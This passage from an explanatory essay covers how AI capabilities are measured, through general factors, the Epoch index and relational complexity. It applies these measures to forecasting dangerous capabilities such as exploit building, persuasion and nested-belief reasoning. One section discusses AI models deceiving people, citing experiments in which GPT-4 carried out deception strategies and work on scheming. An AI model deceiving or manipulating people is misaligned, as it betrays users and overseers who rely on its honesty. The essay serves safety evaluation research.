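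Later studies used newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both took scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so their results aren't independent of each other. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected scores from technical reports and outside evaluations.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
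|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (general factor) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (first component) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) |

The research group Epoch AI got a lower figure from a more varied set of benchmarks. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance. Models score high on the second component if they do well on computer-based office work but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

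The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu kept only factors larger than those found in random data, which left one. But when he predicted a model's score on one economic benchmark from its other scores, a simple average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with linear methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. One number is therefore enough to rank models well, but it probably leaves out some information about what each can do.

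Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models from early 2023 to early 2024, 80% for the next group and 64% for models since September 2024. The last group had four models, far too few to establish a trend. When Krakauer added models one at a time without removing the old ones, the share stayed above 90%. As in the example with eight models, the result depends on which models are included.

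Krakauer also removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so each model's residual scores must sum to nearly zero, which alone forces the average correlation to be about −1/4. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the pattern of which benchmarks still correlate positively may be informative.

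### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the general factor into a scale on which it places both models and benchmarks. The formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and one with 150 should score 72%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

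*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of Epoch's index, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible scores existed, but models tested on hard benchmarks could still be compared with models tested on easy ones through models tested on both. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but their index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. *Messier* (2026) built a similar scale from separate records of AI agents' work, and its ranking of 74 models correlated 0.84 with Epoch's.

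In the formula, *C* describes the model and is essentially a *g* score. *D* describes the benchmark, and Epoch infers it from how well models do. RC, which an analyst can work out in advance, may explain *D*. *g* and RC are therefore competing measures only if capacity estimates, which also describe models, turn out to measure the same thing as *C*.

Epoch's approach can't place a new benchmark on the scale until several models have taken it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that an ECI value has no meaning outside the scale. A time horizon is meaningful on its own because it is a length of human work, and a capacity of four would be too if evaluators could agree on how to count the variables. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI value may shift slightly when new models are added, even if its own scores stay the same, because all the data are fitted together.

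### What produces the common factor

In the eight-model example, the factor came entirely from the difference between old and new models. Real models also improve with time and size, so several researchers have removed these trends and looked at what remained.

After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores, the average correlation among five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns adjusted for model size on a different leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date cut the general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no drop. The estimated general factor gets smaller in each case but doesn't disappear. These adjustments also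 remove some real ability, since newer and larger models are better partly because their developers learned how to improve them.

Many models on public leaderboards are variants of a few originals. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, warns that treating variants as independent makes results look more precise than they are and favours the largest families. But doing so doesn't seem to create the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, and when Zhu kept one entry per base model, the factor's share went up.

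Hardy and colleagues also found that the data fitted a general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The instruction-following factor was almost unrelated to size and depended on how developers had tuned the model. Size and tuning can therefore affect different parts of the same score.

Shared training data is harder to rule out, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Developers also work on many skills at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers do separate work for each skill. Both would produce roughly the same correlations. Epoch AI treats Claude's distinct profile as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models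 exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Psychologists face the same problem with people. Birney and Beckmann describe two theories in which *g* is a by-product, so test scores can correlate without a single underlying ability. In one theory, different tests happen to draw on some of the same mental processes. In the other, separate abilities help one another to develop.

Researchers can run an experiment on language models that would be impossible with people. They could train one copy of a model on quaternary algebra problems and another on the same amount of binary algebra, then test both on grammar. If the first copy improved more than the second on quaternary grammar but not on binary grammar, the training would have strengthened something like a general ability to bind variables. If neither copy improved on grammar, the skill would be specific to algebra, even if algebra and grammar scores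 correlate strongly across models.

### Rating each task on several scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to both RC and *g*. Its method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't require that ability, and higher ratings mean it requires more. A puzzle about a person's false belief might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

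A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, using written descriptions and examples of each level, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. For each of 15 models, they then plotted success against the level of demand on every scale, which gave 18 ability estimates per model. This method is much like reading a capacity from REL's scores, and a model's estimates don't depend on which other models they tested.

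An evaluator predicts a result by comparing the model's ability profile with the question's demand profile. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2. Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to train a program that predicts success on single questions. It did better than programs that used only the text, especially on benchmarks it hadn't seen. They also found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models that reason in writing had the advantage in logic and mathematics, a difference that a single *g* score would not show.

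One of the scales, volume, measures how much work a question contains, so ten additions rate higher on it than one, although the quantitative demand is the same. It serves the same purpose as counting a task's steps separately from its relational complexity.

None of the scales counts how many variables a solver must consider together, judging by the 16 listed in *Scales++* (2025). Zhou and colleagues chose abilities that make sense for machines as well as people, and they consider working memory, the closest human ability to RC, not very informative about AI. The logical reasoning scale probably captures some of the same difficulty. But two questions rated level 4 could have different numbers of interacting variables, and a language model might give a question a high rating because it resembles others known to be hard. The reduction test is much narrower, but it gives the same answer whoever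 runs it.

RC could be another scale in a system like this. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) predicts success from the margin between capability and demand on each scale, and treats how to combine these margins as the central choice. If a strength can make up for a weakness, a model that knows a lot of chemistry might solve a chemistry problem despite a low RC capacity. If it can't, the result depends on the model's smallest margin. The second rule fits RC theory better, except when knowledge lets the solver chunk some of the variables.

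### Testing whether relational complexity adds anything

No published study seems to compare RC scores with a general factor for the same set of models. REL's main results cover only three models, and with three data points even a correlation of 0.99 could arise by chance.

The easiest first step would be to score some of ADeLe's questions for RC and see whether this improves predictions based on the existing 18 scales. The models' answers already exist, so the only new work is for two analysts to score the questions without seeing the results. This would show whether RC helps explain why some questions are harder than others, but 15 models are too few to show whether RC capacity differs from general ability.

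For that, an evaluator could test around 100 models on matched items at several levels of RC, with one entry per base model, and fit a line to each model's results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *A* − *B*(*k* − 2)

Here *p* is the success rate after correcting for guessing and *k* is the relational complexity. *A* reflects how well the model does on binary items, and *B* is how much each extra variable lowers its performance. The capacity estimate is 2 + *A*/*B*, the value of *k* at which *p* falls to 50%. The next table shows two invented models that do equally well on binary items.

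| | *A* | *B* | RC 2 | RC 3 | RC 4 | RC 5 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 4 | 1 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 6 |
| **Model 2** | 4 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 4 |

If these models also had the same ECI, *B* would contain information that the general index misses. But if the ECI predicted *B* almost perfectly across all 100 models, RC items would just be another way to measure general ability. The evaluator should calculate the general index from benchmarks without RC items, because shared items would by themselves make the two measures partly agree.

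A measure of relational complexity is likely to overlap a lot with a general ability factor. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks meant to measure understanding of the physical world. Across 32 models, their first component correlated 0.95 with a general component from other benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), tasks correlated 0.66 on average across 45 models, but only 0.09 once the researchers controlled for general ability. Even with that control, tasks that drew on the same type of skill correlated 0.38 on average, compared with 0.07 for other pairs of tasks.

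The same check would work for RC. The evaluator would measure *B* separately in algebra, grammar and chemistry, remove the part that general ability predicts, and see whether the remainders correlate. If they do, a model that handles extra variables unusually well for its general ability in one domain also tends to do so in the others, as a general capacity for binding would imply. With 20 models, only a remaining correlation above about 0.46 would be distinguishable from chance. With 100 models, the threshold falls to about 0.20. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly, so the models should also have been released within a fairly short period.

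The last comparison matters most to someone choosing between the measures. The evaluator would predict scores on new tasks from the general index alone, then from the index and each model's *B* together, holding out one model family at a time so that no prediction relies on scores from closely related models. As a control, the evaluator would also test the index with scores from items that get longer while their RC stays at two. If those scores improve the predictions as much as *B* does, the gain from *B* comes from having more test results and has little to do with binding.

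Even if *B* added nothing, RC might still be useful for scoring tasks. An evaluator could take a model's capability from existing benchmarks and estimate a new task's difficulty from its RC, its number of steps and its operand complexity. This method would work if it could predict the model's success on a task that no model has attempted, which Epoch's index can't do by itself.

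## Predicting dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and system cards, which report test results. Safeguards take time to prepare, so developers and governments want to know about a dangerous capability before a model has it. Measuring relational complexity would help if it could show which harmful tasks models will soon be able to do.

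### How developers and governments test now

Hacking has the most detailed public results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brings together about 15 tests, several of them from system cards. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Longer ones, called cyber ranges, simulate a network of several machines, and the model must carry out a whole attack alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both kinds. AISI has made its tests progressively harder since 2023 to keep pace with the models, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

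Testers count success in different ways. OpenAI counts a cyber range as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts, while Irregular scores single attempts in CyScenarioBench, its test of long attack scenarios. If attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. Counting any success makes sense for a danger test, because an attacker can usually try again, but the resulting scores are hard to compare with single-attempt scores.

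No published study seems to score any of these tests by relational complexity. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* includes no questions from safety testing. Companies and governments also keep many hacking tests private, so outside analysts can't score them.

### What relational complexity predicts

The predictions below are derivations from the theory, and nobody has tested them directly on dangerous capabilities.

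1. Tasks that resist segmentation should stay out of reach until a model's capacity rises, even if it gets more time.
2. Long tasks made of simple steps should come within reach early, once the model is reliable enough at each step.
3. Knowledge and tools should lower the RC that a task demands, because knowledge supplies chunks and tools take over some of the steps.

Public results on hacking and persuasion give some indirect evidence. In each case, a model's success or failure could depend mainly on binding, knowledge or task length.

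### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI looked for evidence of both skills in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at building exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people may have looked harder. Earlier models were also good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, had reportedly used several other AI tools before Mythos Preview, which found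 only one minor flaw.

A plausible RC analysis would predict this order. A model can segment the search for flaws by checking one piece of code at a time, and many copies can share the work. But an exploit may have to meet several conditions at once, where a change that satisfies one breaks another. However, this analysis is a guess made after the results came out. Mythos Preview may also have known more about software or persisted for longer. Because a model can run an exploit to see whether it works, it can replace some of the binding with trial and error.

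Task length may explain more of Mythos Preview's remaining failures. The model solved nearly everything in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, but completed only 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Mythos 5, which followed in June, completed 36.7%. If each scenario had 20 equally risky steps and any mistake ended the attempt, these scores would correspond to per-step success rates of 94.0% for Mythos Preview, 91.4% for Opus 4.8 and 95.1% for Mythos 5. A small gain in reliability could therefore more than double the score without any rise in capacity.

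A single hard step in each scenario could produce the same scores. Total scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of where each attempt failed could.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as its earlier model K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights, so it first removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company also trained a version with that material left in, then gave both versions three attempts at each task in a set that involved building exploits for real flaws. The score for K3 comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking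 skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still kept 47.7 of the 57.2 percentage points gained since K3, so that material accounts for about a sixth of the gain. On a log-odds scale, which gives more weight to improvements near 100%, it accounts for a little over a quarter.

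The rest of the gain came from other training, which could have improved the model's general knowledge of software, its reliability over long tasks or its capacity to bind variables. The published totals can't show how much each contributed.

The drop from 90.5% to 81% shows that specialist knowledge matters, but it could matter in two ways. The model may lack a fact, which makes it harder to fill one of a relation's arguments (operand complexity), or it may lack a chunk, which leaves it with more variables to consider together. If missing chunks caused the drop, it should be largest on the tasks with the highest RC, but Moonshot hasn't published results for individual tasks. Researchers could study the question safely with an invented board game, by removing either facts about single pieces or examples of useful combinations from a model's training data and testing which removal lowers performance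 more as the positions become more complex.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that highly persuasive AI could help people spread disinformation or run scams. In most of their experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. When most of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

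The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These were the same models with the same capacity for binding, so capacity alone can't explain the lead.

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A series of claims is easy to segment because each can strengthen the case a little on its own. This fits the prediction that models will master tasks early if the tasks are made of many simple steps.

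The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. Yet the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. They may have fitted each claim more closely to what the other person had said, which would mean relating more variables. The study didn't measure this, but human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

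In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Here too the AI did better than professional fundraisers, raising the average donation by 21 pence compared with their 7. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. For a campaign, the number of conversations a model can hold may therefore matter more than how complex each one is.

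### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Halford and colleagues score understanding a false belief as ternary. In their example, a person sees an object put in a box and then leaves, and someone else moves it to a basket. To predict where the person will look, a child has to relate what the person saw, where the object is and where the person thinks it is. Young children can relate any two of these but have difficulty combining all three.

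The reduction test gives a score of three only if the table has enough rows. Halford and colleagues list two cases, one in which the person saw the move and one in which they didn't. The object is in the basket in both, so its location never varies and the two rows form a binary relation. Adding the cases in which the object stays in the box makes the relation ternary.

| Did the person watch to the end? | Where is the object? | Where does the person think it is? |
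|---|---|---|
| Yes | Basket | Basket |
| No | Basket | Box |
| Yes | Box | Box |
| No | Box | Box |

Splitting this table into pairs and rejoining them creates a false row, in which someone who watched the object go into the basket thinks it is in the box.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, such as Amy's belief about where Ben thinks a cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most earlier tests made questions about such beliefs look deeper than they were. If Amy and Ben watched the cake's last move together, that one event settles both what Ben thinks and what Amy thinks he thinks. The paper therefore counts the separate events that settle the successive levels of a question. In one earlier benchmark, only three of 120 four-level questions needed four events. Like the reduction test, this count depends on the facts of the story and not on the wording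 of the question.

They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event. The next table gives the average accuracy of four models that answered directly. The last column is a new calculation of what the models would score if they got each level right 73.5% of the time, independently of the other levels.

| Levels of belief | Average accuracy | Same success rate at each level |
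|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 21.5% |

The calculation is off by up to nine points, but it follows the overall decline, so accumulating errors could explain much of that decline. But the errors were systematic. On four-level questions, 75% of the wrong answers from one smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and 50% of those from another, Qwen3-32B, were the correct answer to a shorter version of the question, because the models had followed only part of the chain.

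With reasoning turned on, the four main models averaged 60.5% at four levels. The average rose to 83.2% when You and colleagues had the models write a record of each event and who knew about it, and had an ordinary program work out the answer from the records. The program deals with one level at a time, so a solver that can keep notes can segment a nested belief. For such a solver, extra levels make the question longer but don't necessarily raise its RC.

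People find these questions hard too. In a small pilot, participants who couldn't reread the stories answered about 9% of the four-level and five-level questions correctly. The pilot tested memory as well as reasoning, so it doesn't show that models are better than people at understanding minds.

### What nested beliefs imply about deception

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a deceiver has to plan for another person to hold a false belief. By the 1998 analysis, that is a ternary relation, so a simple lie doesn't require four levels of belief, and a model that fails the harder questions may still be able to deceive someone. In Hagendorff's 2024 experiments, GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies that an older GPT-3 model couldn't, even in simple scenarios.

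A model may be able to deceive without having a reason to. Hagendorff's prompts described what each character knew and gave the model a goal it could achieve by deceiving someone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that success under these conditions doesn't show that the model developed a deceptive goal of its own. In *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), strategic deception also requires that the model pursue goals and understand its own situation, and an RC score measures neither.

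To maintain a lie among many people, the liar has to remember what each person has heard and check each new statement against it. This is a long task of mostly simple steps, so the theory would predict that good notes help a model more than extra binding capacity does.

### Why a high score can't rule out a danger

Suppose an evaluator scores a harmful task at six, estimates a model's capacity at four, and concludes that the model can't do the task. That conclusion holds only if nobody can find a way to segment the task or chunk its variables. Halford and colleagues say the same about people, whose capacity limits rule out a task only when both methods are blocked.

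Their balance scale example shows how quickly instruction can remove a limit. To predict which side will go down, a person has to relate four quantities, the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. Even adults rarely work out the right rule unaided, but anyone who can multiply can follow it by multiplying weight by distance on each side and comparing the results. With a weight of 3 at distance 4 on the left and a weight of 2 at distance 6 on the right, both products are 12, so the scale balances. Being told the rule reduces the task from quaternary to ternary.

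A model could get a decomposition from its user, another model or a new tool. The program for nested beliefs raised the accuracy of existing models by more than 20 points without changing their weights. If an evaluator had concluded that those models couldn't answer four-level questions, that conclusion would have been out of date once the program existed.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can retest the model when a new method appears, and restrict access if necessary. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The claim that a task is too complex for a model is a particularly weak reason to release its weights, because the claim would have to stay true for every way of breaking down the task that anyone finds later.

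As with any RC score, the analyst should record the assumed steps before the test, so that an unexpected success counts against the prediction. If the task is harmful, the analyst should keep the record confidential.

### Finding the step that holds a model back

RC is more useful for working out why a model fails. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on a simulated network attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. The later steps required longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the stopping point alone doesn't show which of these K3 lacked.

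An evaluator working in a closed test environment could give the model one kind of help at a time:

| Help given at the difficult step | Likely limit if the model now succeeds |
|---|---|
| The facts it needs | Knowledge |
| A fresh start with all earlier steps completed | Length |
| The step divided into smaller ones | Binding, or planning how to divide it |

You et al. did something similar with nested beliefs. On 90 questions, their system scored 73.1% with records the models wrote and 100% with correct records, so the errors came from the models' records rather than from the program that answered the questions.

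The kind of help that lets a model succeed also indicates how close it is to having the dangerous capability. A model that lacks only a few facts could complete the task for anyone who knows them, so a developer should treat the capability as nearly present. A model that fails even when given the facts and with the step divided into parts is probably further from having it. An attacker could use the same results to work out what help to provide, so evaluators have good reason to share them only with people responsible for safeguards.

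### Comparing forecasts

A model's rank on a general capability index can be a poor guide to its ability at a specific dangerous skill. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 came third on one such index, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading US models at hacking and couldn't solve the hardest levels of an exploit-building test. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, almost matched GPT-5 on a general knowledge test (89.3% against 89.8%) but scored only 40.0% on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

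An index built only from hacking tests measures the skill more directly, but extrapolating Epoch AI's trend would still have predicted exploits as good as Mythos Preview's about seven months later than they appeared. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that the model fits the trend after accounting for developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but a forecaster would have needed to know about that increase in size beforehand.

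Time horizons should be better suited to long attack scenarios, and the CyScenarioBench scores allow a rough check. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a scenario, Mythos Preview's score of 29.2% means that the scenarios were about 1.8 times as long as its 50% horizon. Mythos 5 came out nine weeks later. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found for its largely software tasks, the horizon would have grown by 49% and the score would have risen to about 44%, compared with the actual 36.7%. This is quite close for a growth rate measured on other tasks, but it is a single case, and the calculation treats all the scenarios as equally long.

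RC can't yet produce a forecast like this, because nobody has tracked a capacity estimate across generations of models. It might still predict the order in which models learn tasks of similar length. Government institutes have years of results for old capture-the-flag challenges, and could use these challenges to run the blind scoring test suggested earlier for METR's tasks. If RC does predict the order, models will have solved lower-RC challenges before higher-RC ones that take a skilled person about as long and need similar knowledge.
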